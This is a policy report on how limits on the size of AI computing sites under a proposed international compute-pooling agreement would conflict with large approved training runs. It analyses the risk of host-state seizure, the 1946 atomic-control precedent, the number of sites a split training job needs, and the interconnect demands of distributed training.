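# Limits on the size of AI computing sites and the ability to run large approved training jobs

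## Why do site limits conflict with large training jobs?

A site limit is a ceiling on the computing capacity that one facility may hold under an international agreement on artificial intelligence. Site limits are part of proposals for a pooled compute regime, in which states place their advanced AI chips in declared, monitored facilities under shared rules. The country where a facility is located, called the host state, could take it over. A low site limit reduces what the host state would gain by doing so, but it also makes large AI models harder to train, because the biggest ones need more chips working together than a small site can hold. No pooled compute regime exists, so no government has yet had to set a limit.

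### Training, chips and sites

A modern AI model consists mainly of weights, which are hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights. The developer's computers run a batch of data through the model, measure how far the output is from the target, and calculate the gradient, which is the direction each weight should move to reduce the error. They then adjust all the weights slightly and repeat the process with the next batch. Each round takes a predictable number of additions and multiplications, and the total grows with the number of weights and the amount of data. Engineers measure this total in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part.

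FLOP appeals to people who draft rules because a developer can calculate how much a training run will use before starting it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would rather limit training by what the finished system can do. Nobody can confidently predict that, so they use computation as a proxy. The relationship between computation and capability changes over time, because better algorithms cut the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability, by about threefold every year on the historical trend they cite.

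The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer models have probably passed it, since the computation used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. An NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At that speed, one H100 would take about 16,000 years to repeat Grok 4's training. A hundred thousand would take about two months, and longer in practice, because real training runs use only part of the chips' peak speed, a share engineers call utilisation.

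Chips differ, so Scher and colleagues, like Epoch AI, express capacity in H100-equivalents. A cluster is a set of chips joined by fast links, called the interconnect, so that they can work on one job. The links matter as much as the chips because, in ordinary training, the new weights must be synchronised across the whole cluster before the next round can start. A site is the building or campus that houses the chips. It may contain one huge cluster or many separate ones, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns that a whole data centre does not necessarily serve a single training run.

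In September 2024, the largest AI computing site, Colossus 1, held about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest site has since doubled every seven months. Its *Colossus 2* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the Colossus 2 site in Memphis, Tennessee, held about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, drew on 946 megawatts of power for its computers and had cost nearly $36 billion. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site will reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028. Any site limit low enough to concern a frontier developer would therefore conflict with the industry's move to larger sites.

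### The seizure problem

The MIRI draft shows roughly what pooling would involve. Each state would have 120 days to locate its larger chip clusters and move them into declared facilities. It would give an international technical body a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval, and inspectors would have physical access. Private owners could keep their chips, and those in large data centres could stay there.

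These measures let other states see what happens inside a facility, but they don't stop the host from sending in soldiers. The host controls the roads, the police and the power supply, and inspectors who are locked out can do little except raise the alarm. A host that seized a working site would gain the chips, the software that runs them and any weights stored there, and it could start its own training run.

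Other states would then try to disable the site, cut it off or force its return. The time this takes is the breakout window. The size of the site determines how much training the host can complete in that window, and the seizure succeeds if the total reaches decisive compute, the amount that would give the host the capability the regime is meant to deny it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that breakout could come too quickly in a world that keeps its AI chips. If states scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their proposal still keeps the chips so that existing AI systems can be used. It relies on strong verification and a will to enforce the rules to guard against a quick breakout, and a site limit would reduce that reliance.

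Governments already face a milder form of the problem. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) examines American-run facilities in other countries, with no pooling involved. Local law may let the host country compel a company to disclose data or change its operations. The host can also gain leverage because companies have sunk so much money there. According to the paper, AI is distinctive in how much value sits in a single facility and how quickly losing access to it could become a strategic disadvantage. The stakes are growing. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 owns and OpenAI is to use, will grow from 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 to 2 million at the start of 2028.

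The same analysts give a reason why a state that seized a site might not keep it for long. Data centres are hard to hide and often easy to break, and losing cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East, cutting power and setting off fire-suppression systems that caused water damage. If other states were willing to do something similar to a seized site, the breakout window could be short. Engineering estimates can't settle whether they would be willing, for instance against a nuclear-armed host, because that is a political question.

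### A ceiling is not a registration threshold

Draft agreements on AI contain several numbers that a reader could mistake for a site limit. The best known is probably MIRI's registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. Any linked set of chips above that size must go into a declared, monitored facility, but the owner may keep adding chips as long as they meet the duties that apply above the threshold.

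Scher and colleagues chose 16 because of what a small, unmonitored cluster could do. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own that many. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft starts to require approval for a training run. They would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the draft bans training unless the technical body grants an exception. This reasoning doesn't address seizure, and a state could put a million chips in one declared campus and still fully comply with the draft's article on consolidating chips.

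| Rule | What it measures | What happens above the number | Value in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration threshold | Capacity of a linked set of chips | The chips go into a declared, monitored facility | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Training threshold | Total FLOP of one run | The run needs approval, then becomes illegal | 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Site limit | Capacity of one facility | The operator may add no more chips | None |

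If anything, the draft favours bigger sites. It bars states from spreading their chips over so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and it lets the technical body order them to consolidate further. This is because a few large sites are easier to find, monitor and disable if a state breaks the agreement. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000, but sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

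A site limit would make inspection less convenient by spreading chips across more sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the world's stock of AI chips at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. That stock would fill at least 150 sites under a limit of 100,000 per site, and at least 1,500 under a limit of 10,000. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. The stock has grown since Epoch AI's estimate, so the true counts would be higher. A moderate limit still looks manageable for inspectors, but it creates a harder problem for large training jobs.

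### The precedent of 1946

Spreading dangerous plants among nations, so that none gains by seizing the ones on its own soil, is an old idea. In January 1946 the US government asked five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group. That March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would itself run every intrinsically dangerous operation, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. The document is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state whose committee commissioned it.

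To guard against seizure, Barnard and colleagues wanted the Authority's charter to contain a plan for siting its property "so that a strategic balance may be maintained among nations", even if the Authority or the United Nations collapsed. They did not expect guards to stop a host country from seizing a plant, since a United Nations force "could be little more than a token". They argued that the real protection would be similar plants and stocks in other countries, so that a seizure need not leave anyone else at a disadvantage. Production plants would therefore be allocated among nations on strategic grounds, and each host would choose only the location within its borders.

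Two further safeguards supported the balance. First, the Authority would keep its stocks of bomb material as small as good engineering allowed and, as far as practicable, in forms unsuitable for weapons. Second, there would be time to respond, because a seizure would be an unmistakable alarm and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that the seizing state would then need "a year or more" to make enough weapons to matter in a war.

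The precedent supports a pooled compute regime less than it first appears to. Barnard and colleagues relied mainly on parity, in which other states hold as much as the one that defects, and they set no limit on the size of a plant. A site limit has the stricter aim of keeping any seized site too small to matter, whatever other states hold. Parity also offers less protection when the defector can finish quickly. A host that seized a reactor would still have needed a long time to build a usable arsenal, whereas a host that seizes an AI site already has the hardware it needs and is delayed by little more than the time it takes to secure the site and complete a run.

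Site limits conflict with large training jobs mainly because training is harder to divide among sites than plutonium production. The planners of 1946 did not have to deal with this problem, because plutonium from two small plants is as good as plutonium from one large plant. The Authority could therefore divide its production among many countries with little harm to its own programme. In training, two sites that each do half the arithmetic produce one large model only if they keep exchanging results during the run. Otherwise they produce two smaller models.

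No one tested their scheme, either. The United States proposed a version of it to the United Nations in June 1946, and in December the Soviet Union declined to endorse it because it feared the plan would preserve the American monopoly. A pooled compute regime would begin from a similar imbalance, since most of the large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States.

### The two aims and the ways out

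A pooled regime with site limits has two conflicting aims. Capacity per site should be low so that no host can gain by seizing a site, but training runs that the regime has approved for an international project or a licensed developer need a great deal of capacity in one place.

Site limits conflict with large training jobs mainly when a regime wants to approve work at the frontier. They would hardly conflict under the MIRI draft's ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, because a site with 1,000 H100s, working at 40 per cent of peak speed, could finish the largest ordinarily permitted run in about a month. But Scher and colleagues leave room for frontier work, since a globally monitored development project is among the conditions they suggest for lifting their restrictions.

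The conflict gets worse over time. If past trends held for two more years, a frontier run would be about 25 times larger, while the computation needed to reach any fixed level of capability would fall to about a ninth. A site limit that at first allowed the approved job and was low enough for safety could end up too low for the job and too high for safety. A regime that restricted research into better algorithms, as the MIRI draft would, might slow the fall in computation needed, and it could slow the growth in run size by approving fewer or smaller runs.

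One solution is to keep the sites small and split the job among them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one. They warn that a state could use the same methods to run a forbidden job across groups of perhaps 5,000 chips that each look harmless. The methods would also help approved jobs, though splitting a job adds overhead that depends on how much data must travel between the sites and how often.

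Designers could instead allow larger sites but make each one less useful to whoever seizes it, for example by using chips that stop working when partners abroad withhold their cooperation. This would shorten the breakout window without reducing the site's capacity. The approach is vulnerable because the host physically possesses the hardware and has engineers who can try to disable the lock.

The remaining option is to accept one large site and guard it better, by choosing its host carefully, strengthening its defences and having a credible way to shut it down. The 1946 consultants doubted that guards would be effective, and their reasoning still holds for a site deep inside a powerful country. Shutting a site down may be more promising than defending it. Scher and colleagues think other states could probably disable a data centre without much collateral damage, even near a city.

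## When does a site limit stop an approved job?

A site limit stops an approved job when the job needs more computing speed than one site may have and the project has too few sites to share the work. A short calculation, original to this report, gives the number of sites the job would need.

### Deriving the condition

The site limit restricts how much training a host could complete after seizing a site. Let D be decisive compute, the training total that the host must not reach, and let B be the breakout window. A host that seizes a site performing S useful FLOP per second completes S × B FLOP before the window closes, so the site limit has to hold S to D ÷ B. S is the chips' peak speed multiplied by their utilisation, because only useful FLOP count.

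The approved job requires J FLOP, and the regime gives the project time T to finish it, so the project must average J ÷ T FLOP per second. If J ÷ T is no more than D ÷ B, one site at the limit can do the whole job and the two aims don't conflict.

Rearranged, the test is that J ÷ D must not exceed T ÷ B. A project can therefore use more than decisive compute on a single site only if it has proportionately more time than the breakout window. If that window is 180 days, a project with 360 days can run a job of up to twice decisive compute on one site. A project with only 60 days can run at most a third of decisive compute there, so even a modest job can fail the test.

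If one site is too slow, the project has to split the job. Sites that work together lose some time to exchanging results, so let e be the share of their combined speed that they keep. A number of sites N, each at the limit, then delivers N × e × (D ÷ B) useful FLOP per second. This has to be at least J ÷ T, which gives

**N ≥ (J × B) ÷ (D × T × e)**

with N rounded up to a whole number.

The result holds only if each site is in a different country. A government that hosted two sites could seize both and train at twice the permitted speed, so the limit applies to all the computing capacity in a country combined, and N is the number of host countries as well as the number of sites. A host with undeclared chips could add those too. The formula also applies only if the host starts training from scratch, because a checkpoint of a partly trained model would give it a head start.

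### An example with ten sites

Suppose that decisive compute (D) is 10²⁶ FLOP, a purely illustrative value, and the breakout window is 180 days. The approved job is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and the project has 100 days to finish it. The chips run at 40 per cent utilisation, and e is 0.9, meaning that exchanging updates between sites slows training by a tenth.

A window of 180 days is about 15.6 million seconds, so the site limit is 6.4 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP per second. One H100 at 40 per cent utilisation delivers about 396 trillion of these per second, so the limit is about 16,000 H100-equivalents per site.

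The approved job needs 5.8 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP per second, which is nine times the limit. A single site would need about 146,000 H100-equivalents to run it. Nine sites at the limit would be enough if splitting the job lost no throughput. Splitting loses a tenth, so the job needs ten sites, which together hold about 162,000 H100-equivalents.

Ten sites leave no spare capacity. If one dropped out at the start, the other nine would need 111 days. If the sites kept 89 per cent of their speed instead of 90, the project would need an eleventh site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a run across 23 sites designed to take at most 5 per cent longer than it would on one. Even with a network that efficient, the example would still need ten sites.

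If the host and the project get the same performance from their chips, utilisation affects how many chips a site may hold but not how many sites the job needs. A host that managed only 20 per cent utilisation would get half as much computation from each chip as the project, so the limit could double to about 32,000 H100-equivalents and the job would need only five sites. A difference in arithmetic precision could instead increase the number of sites. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If the host could train in 8-bit while the approved job needed 16-bit, the regime would have to halve the original limit, and the project would need 20 sites. A cautious regime would assume that the host is at least as skilled as the project.

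### Which input matters most?

| Change to the example | Site limit (H100-equivalents) | Sites needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16,000 | 10 |
| Breakout window of 20 days | 146,000 | 1 |
| Breakout window of 30 days | 97,000 | 2 |
| Breakout window of 365 days | 8,000 | 21 |
| Job must finish in 50 days | 16,000 | 20 |
| Job may take 270 days | 16,000 | 4 |
| Decisive compute of 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,600 | 100 |
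| Decisive compute of 10²⁷ FLOP | 162,000 | 1 |

Doubling the breakout window has the same effect on the number of sites as halving either the job's duration or decisive compute. The three differ in how much each can plausibly change.

Duration is the term with the least room to increase. Allowing nine months instead of 100 days cuts the number of sites from ten to four without weakening security, because the site limit stays the same. To fit the job on one site, though, the regime would have to allow 900 days, almost two and a half years. Few developers would want to train for so long, since a rival who started later would have better chips and algorithms. Still, Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase in training computation since 2018 to longer runs, and suggests that if runs stop getting longer, developers could use more chips or spread training over more clusters.

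The breakout window could be anything from days to years, depending on what other states can and will do. In the example, the site limit stops conflicting with the approved job once the window is down to 20 days. A military strike takes far less time than that, and a negotiated return could easily take far more. Shortening the window is the most useful change a regime could work on, because a reliable way to disable a seized site within 20 days would let the whole job run in one place.

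Decisive compute affects the answer more than any other input. Varying it by a factor of ten in either direction moves the answer between one site and a hundred. It is also the input that changes without anyone deciding to change it.

### Sites and training runs at the end of 2026

A limit of 16,000 H100-equivalents is very small by industry standards. The largest AI site in December 2025, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, held about 370,000. Lee (2025) calculated that month, in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, that the site could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, 23 times a month. In proportion, a site at the limit could complete about one such run a month.

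Sites have grown a good deal since then. Epoch AI now puts Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, a third more than its August estimate, and ranks OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, second. The table compares these and some smaller sites with the limit in the example. The last column shows how long a host that seized the site would take to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation.

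| Site | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the limit | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | 1,475,000 | 91 | 2 days |
| Stargate Abilene, United States | 1,019,000 | 63 | 3 days |
| New Carlisle, United States | 818,000 | 50 | 4 days |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia (projected for October 2026) | 490,000 | 30 | 6 days |
| Stargate UAE (projected for December 2026) | 250,000 | 15 | 12 days |
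| Huawei Horinger, China | 81,000 | 5 | 36 days |

The figure for Huawei's site comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), and the figures for Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates come from Epoch AI's June 2026 data. That dataset concentrates on large sites, and the smallest one in operation held about 32,000 H100-equivalents, twice the limit. A regime with these numbers would have to break up or partly empty every major AI site.

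These comparisons depend on how Epoch AI counts chips and sites. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit speed, whereas the example uses 16-bit speed. An H100 counts as one on either definition, and the two agree for any chip that is twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit. The times in the table are the shortest possible, because they assume that every chip on the site works on a single job. Epoch AI treats buildings as one site if they share an owner or operator and are within roughly 10 kilometres of each other, whether or not a network joins them. A regime would need a similar rule, because otherwise an operator could put up ten buildings close together, each just under the limit, and the host could quickly seize them all.

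Recent training runs are also larger than the job in the example. Grok 4 remains the largest run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was probably about twice as large. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for Astra. With J at 10²⁷ and everything else unchanged, the approved job would need 20 sites.

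OpenAI used more than 100,000 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell chips for the run, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). Epoch AI counts 110,000 such chips as 278,000 H100-equivalents, so OpenAI used at least 250,000 of these equivalents, about 15 times what one limited site could hold. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would take just under four months to complete 10²⁷ FLOP, so it is reasonable to assume that a job of this kind lasts 100 days. OpenAI did the pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data, at its Stargate site in Texas, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

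OpenAI next plans to bring 400,000 chips online. If they are only as fast as the current ones, they will equal about a million H100s. Based on the trend up to November 2025, Epoch AI expected the largest training run to use the equivalent of around 2.5 million H100s by late 2027. A job that size would need more than 170 sites of the maximum allowed size.

### How progress erodes a fixed limit

Suppose a regime fixes its limit at 16,000 H100-equivalents. Decisive compute still falls as researchers improve model design, data selection and training settings, because each FLOP then adds more to the model's capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes AI companies spending a great deal of computation on experiments to find the best training recipes before they commit to a long run. As an example of how much this can matter, the article cites Grok 4, which xAI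 pretrained on more data than any earlier model. Assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made.

A host could benefit from these improvements without making any itself, because some are public and others would be in the software on the site it seized. If the leading companies kept their best methods secret and away from the pooled sites, decisive compute might fall more slowly for a host than for them, but it would still fall.

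Frontier training runs, by contrast, are growing, because developers use their gains to build better models instead of cheaper ones. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) attributes the fivefold annual growth in training computation to developers running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better chips. A site limit expressed in H100-equivalents restricts both the number and the quality of chips at any one site. If the duration of a run is also fixed, developers can keep increasing training computation only by adding sites.

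The next table extends the example by two years. In it, decisive compute falls by a factor of three each year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite, and the approved job grows by a factor of five each year to stay at the frontier.

| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive compute (FLOP) | 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Time a seized site needs to reach it | 180 days | 60 days | 20 days |
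| Approved job (FLOP) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.25 × 10²⁸ |
| Sites needed if the limit stays fixed | 10 | 50 | 250 |
| Limit that would restore 180 days (H100-equivalents) | 16,000 | 5,400 | 1,800 |
| Sites needed at that lower limit | 10 | 150 | 2,250 |

Under the fixed limit, the time other states have to respond to a seizure falls from 180 days to 20 within two years. By then the approved job needs 250 sites, which is more than the number of countries in the world, so it is impossible if each site needs its own host country. Lowering the limit to restore the original protection would make the number of sites grow fifteenfold a year. Both growth rates are extrapolations and either could change, but the conflict gets worse for as long as decisive compute falls and the approved job doesn't shrink with it.

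The regime could make the problem worse by setting its limit in terms of electrical power. Analysts can estimate a site's power from satellite images of its cooling equipment, but chips keep doing more computing with each megawatt. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten. At those rates, a site held to a fixed number of megawatts could gain about 40 per cent in computing capacity every year. A power limit would also treat states unequally. 16,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 14 megawatts at the efficiency of Colossus 2 and about 34 at that of Huawei's Horinger site.

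A site limit hinders approved work much less if the regime approves only jobs that reach a fixed level of capability, instead of jobs at the frontier. Better algorithms then reduce the compute that the approved job needs at the same rate as they reduce decisive compute. If the regime also lowers the limit at that rate, the job in the example still needs ten sites, each a third as large as a year earlier. If the regime leaves the limit unchanged, the job needs only four sites after one year and one site after two. By then, however, a host that seized that one site would need only 20 days to reach decisive compute.

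## Which parts of training need chips close together?

A training job can be split among several small sites with little loss of efficiency if the sites rarely need each other's results. During some parts of training, a chip multiplies two blocks of numbers in a millisecond and may need a result from another chip before it can start the next multiplication. A chip that generates practice problems, however, can work alone for hours. A limit on site size therefore hinders some kinds of approved work much more than others.

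Developers can avoid the problem by building one large site. Epoch AI expects companies to do this wherever they can get enough power, and to link distant sites only where they can't. Long links add points of failure and make it harder to schedule work and save checkpoints, and every extra site needs its own permits and skilled workers. One large site is also safer if training methods change, because it can run any method that works on scattered sites, plus those that need too much communication to run on scattered sites.

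### Four ways to divide the work

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers have to divide the model among chips as well as the data. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) derives how many numbers the chips must exchange under each of the four basic methods. The amounts below come from applying its formulas to a model with 100 layers and about 120 billion weights, which adjusts its weights after every 4 million tokens (words or parts of words). The model represents each token as a list of 12,288 numbers, which every layer transforms in turn.

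Tensor parallelism splits a single matrix multiplication across several chips. The weights in a layer form large grids of numbers, called matrices, and each chip holds part of one. The chips must add their partial results together before any of them can continue. They do this in every layer, once on the way forward through the model and once on the way back, when they calculate the gradient. If two groups of chips split the example model this way, they would have to move about 39 terabytes for each weight update.

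Delay is as much of a problem as data volume. For Falcon-180B, a model of similar size, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that one matrix multiplication takes about a millisecond on an A100, the chip that preceded the H100. NVIDIA measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between data centres in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres apart. Chips that split a matrix between the two sites would spend most of their time waiting, however much data the link could carry, so developers keep tensor parallelism within a server or a rack.

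Expert parallelism applies to models whose layers each contain many specialised sub-networks, called experts. A small router picks one or a few experts for each token. Different chips hold different experts, so tokens have to travel to the right chip in every layer. With two groups of chips and one expert per token, the example model would move about 10 terabytes per update. Using several experts per token would increase that amount.

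This traffic can slow down even within a building. Prime Intellect, a company that builds open tools for scattered training, uses expert parallelism for GLM-5, a model with about 800 billion weights from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale* reports that the standard software for exchanging tokens worked well among the eight chips of one server but slowed down significantly across several servers. Its engineers needed a specialised library to recover the speed.

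Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a run of successive layers. A group sends each token's list of numbers to the next group only at the end of its run, and the matching gradient later comes back. With two groups, this traffic is about 0.2 terabytes per update. The main drawback is idle time, because the later groups must wait for the first results. Developers reduce it by cutting the batch into small pieces that follow each other through the layers. With P groups and m pieces, the simplest schedule leaves chips idle for (P − 1) ÷ (P − 1 + m) of the time. Four groups are idle 43 per cent of the time with four pieces and about 5 per cent with 60. Newer schedules can remove almost all the idle time by moving part of the gradient calculation into the gaps.

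In data parallelism, each group of chips has a complete copy of the model and processes a different share of the data. The groups exchange gradients once per update and otherwise work independently. Two copies of the example model would exchange about 0.5 terabytes each time. This is more than pipeline parallelism sends, but it doesn't grow with the amount of data in the batch, so larger batches need less communication per unit of computation.

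| Method | What the chips exchange | How often | Data per update | Time at 1 terabit per second each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Partial results of a multiplication | In every layer, forward and back | 39 TB | 157 seconds |
| Expert | Tokens | In every layer, forward and back | 10 TB | 39 seconds |
| Pipeline | Tokens at one boundary | Once each way for each piece of the batch | 0.2 TB | 0.8 seconds |
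| Data | Gradients | Once per update | 0.5 TB | 1.9 seconds |

All the figures assume two groups of chips and two bytes per number. For comparison, 4,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would need about 1.8 seconds to do the arithmetic for one update. A one-terabit-per-second long-distance link could roughly keep up with pipeline or data parallelism if the chips kept calculating while the data travelled. With tensor parallelism, the same link would make training almost ninety times slower.

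In practice, developers combine the methods and run each over a suitable link. For training that spans data centres, NVIDIA recommends keeping tensor and expert parallelism inside each centre and using only data or pipeline parallelism between centres.

### What the links can carry

The fastest links between chips are the shortest. NVIDIA's NVLink connects eight H100s in a server, or 72 newer chips in a rack. NVIDIA lists 900 gigabytes per second per chip for the H100's generation, 1,800 for the next generation, Blackwell, and 3,600 for Rubin, which it launched in January 2026. These figures combine both directions, as Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 Becomes the Backbone of Rubin Rack-Scale AI Architecture* makes clear for Blackwell, so a chip can send data at only half the listed rate.

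Network cards connect the servers and racks across a building. They carry 400 gigabits per second for each chip in most current machines and 800 in the latest Blackwell clusters, according to Prime Intellect's *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (2026). WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* gives 1,600 for Rubin. The table lists the speeds of both kinds of link in the same unit.

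| Link (gigabits per second per chip, each way) | H100 or H200 | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, within a server or rack | 3,600 | 7,200 | 14,400 |
| Network across the building | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |

In all three generations, a chip can send nine times as much within its rack as across the building. Bandwidth drops more steeply between sites. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts ordinary connections between cloud regions at 1 to 10 gigabits per second, and many chips may have to share each one. Dedicated cables carry far more but also serve far more chips. The MAREA cable under the Atlantic can carry 200 terabits per second, according to Epoch AI. If two sites with 16,000 H100s each had the whole cable to themselves, each chip's share would be 12.5 gigabits per second, about a thirtieth of what it gets across the building.

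### How large can a run grow?

Even within one site, communication eventually limits the size of a run. A model's layers must be computed in order, and its weights must be updated one step at a time. Developers can use more data in each update so that more chips can work at once, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, the gradient is already accurate and extra data adds little. As a run grows, each chip therefore gets smaller pieces of work and spends more of its time moving numbers.

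Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs of increasing size and searched for the best mix of the four methods for each. With H100s in groups of eight on a fast network within the building, utilisation fell below 80 per cent of what a single chip can sustain once the run reached about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. For models divided into experts, this happened at 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At around 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, a three-month run became impossible at any utilisation, because the unavoidable delays alone took three months.

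Shorter delays and higher bandwidth help mostly in combination. Cutting every delay to a tenth raised the lower threshold to about 10²⁹ FLOP, and connecting all the chips at NVLink speed raised it to 4 × 10²⁹. Doing both raised it to 5 × 10³¹. The results depend more on the assumed rate at which the useful batch size grows with the run. A more optimistic growth rule, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, raised the threshold to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. The simulation also leaves out hardware failures, which would lower the threshold.

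Current training runs are some way below these thresholds. GPT-6 Astra, at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, used about a twentieth of the computation at which H100 clusters would start to lose efficiency. If computation grows fivefold a year, the largest runs would reach that level in just under two years. A three-month run of that size would need about 6.5 million H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, more than four times the capacity of Colossus 2. If a regime capped sites at tens of thousands of chips, runs at a single site would reach that cap long before data movement limited them.

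Newer hardware has changed the balance between computing speed and bandwidth less than its headline speeds suggest. NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips at 160 billion billion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or 4,000 trillion per chip, about four times the speed of an H100. The rack and building links are also four times as fast, so a Rubin chip has about as much bandwidth per calculation as an H100. In 8-bit arithmetic it has less than half as much, because computing speed rose almost ninefold.

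The larger change is that 72 chips now share the fastest links, up from eight. In most of the clusters that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph examined, the links between groups of chips were the tightest constraint, so keeping more traffic inside each group should raise the threshold. These changes do little for training across separate sites. A bigger rack keeps more tensor and expert traffic on short links, but the gradients still have to cross the long link between sites.

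### Pretraining

Pretraining depends most on exchanges between chips, because the copies of the model must share gradients after every batch. In an example from *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), a batch takes four seconds to process and one second to synchronise, so the chips spend a fifth of their time waiting. If synchronising over the public internet takes 60 seconds instead, the chips do useful work only about 6 per cent of the time.

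A project with several sites can improve either number in that example, using dedicated fibre to shorten each exchange or low-communication training to make exchanges less frequent. Pretraining across scattered sites is therefore possible, but it is the part of a programme where a site limit creates real engineering work.

### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning and its ability to carry out tasks. The model makes many attempts at a problem, such as one in mathematics or programming. A program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. One group of chips, the trainer, calculates the adjustments. Other groups, the generators, produce the attempts and can be far from the trainer.

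This arrangement suits slow links because the generators never exchange gradients. They send back text and scores, which take up very little space. Kryś and colleagues note that a model can easily run forward a thousand times for each backward pass the trainer makes to adjust its weights. The only heavy traffic goes to the generators, which need fresh weights as the model changes.

Even with a small model, generators on a slow link can spend most of their time waiting for new weights. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes. Ruan and colleagues calculate that sending it takes 1.3 seconds at 100 gigabits per second and 128 seconds at 1 gigabit per second, while generating a batch of attempts takes about 45 seconds.

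To reduce the wait, the generators can carry on with slightly outdated weights while the new ones travel, and the trainer can send only the weights that changed. Reinforcement learning typically adjusts weights by about a hundredth as much as pretraining does, so many of the adjustments vanish when the trainer rounds the weights to 16 bits. Ruan and colleagues found that only 1 to 3 per cent of the weights changed in each step, in models with up to 72 billion weights. Sending only the changes to an 8-billion-weight model cut the traffic by a factor of 79 without losing any information. Their system came within 9 per cent of the speed of an ideal single data centre, with machines in up to four regions across North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar saving, up to a hundredfold, for models including one with 30 billion weights.

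These experiments used small models, but the method looks practical for large ones too. GLM-5.2, the successor to GLM-5, is 1.6 terabytes and would take 21 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. If the same 79-fold saving applied, an update would take about 16 seconds. Prime Intellect completes a training step on GLM-5 in just under five minutes, so the generators could receive each update well before the next one was ready.

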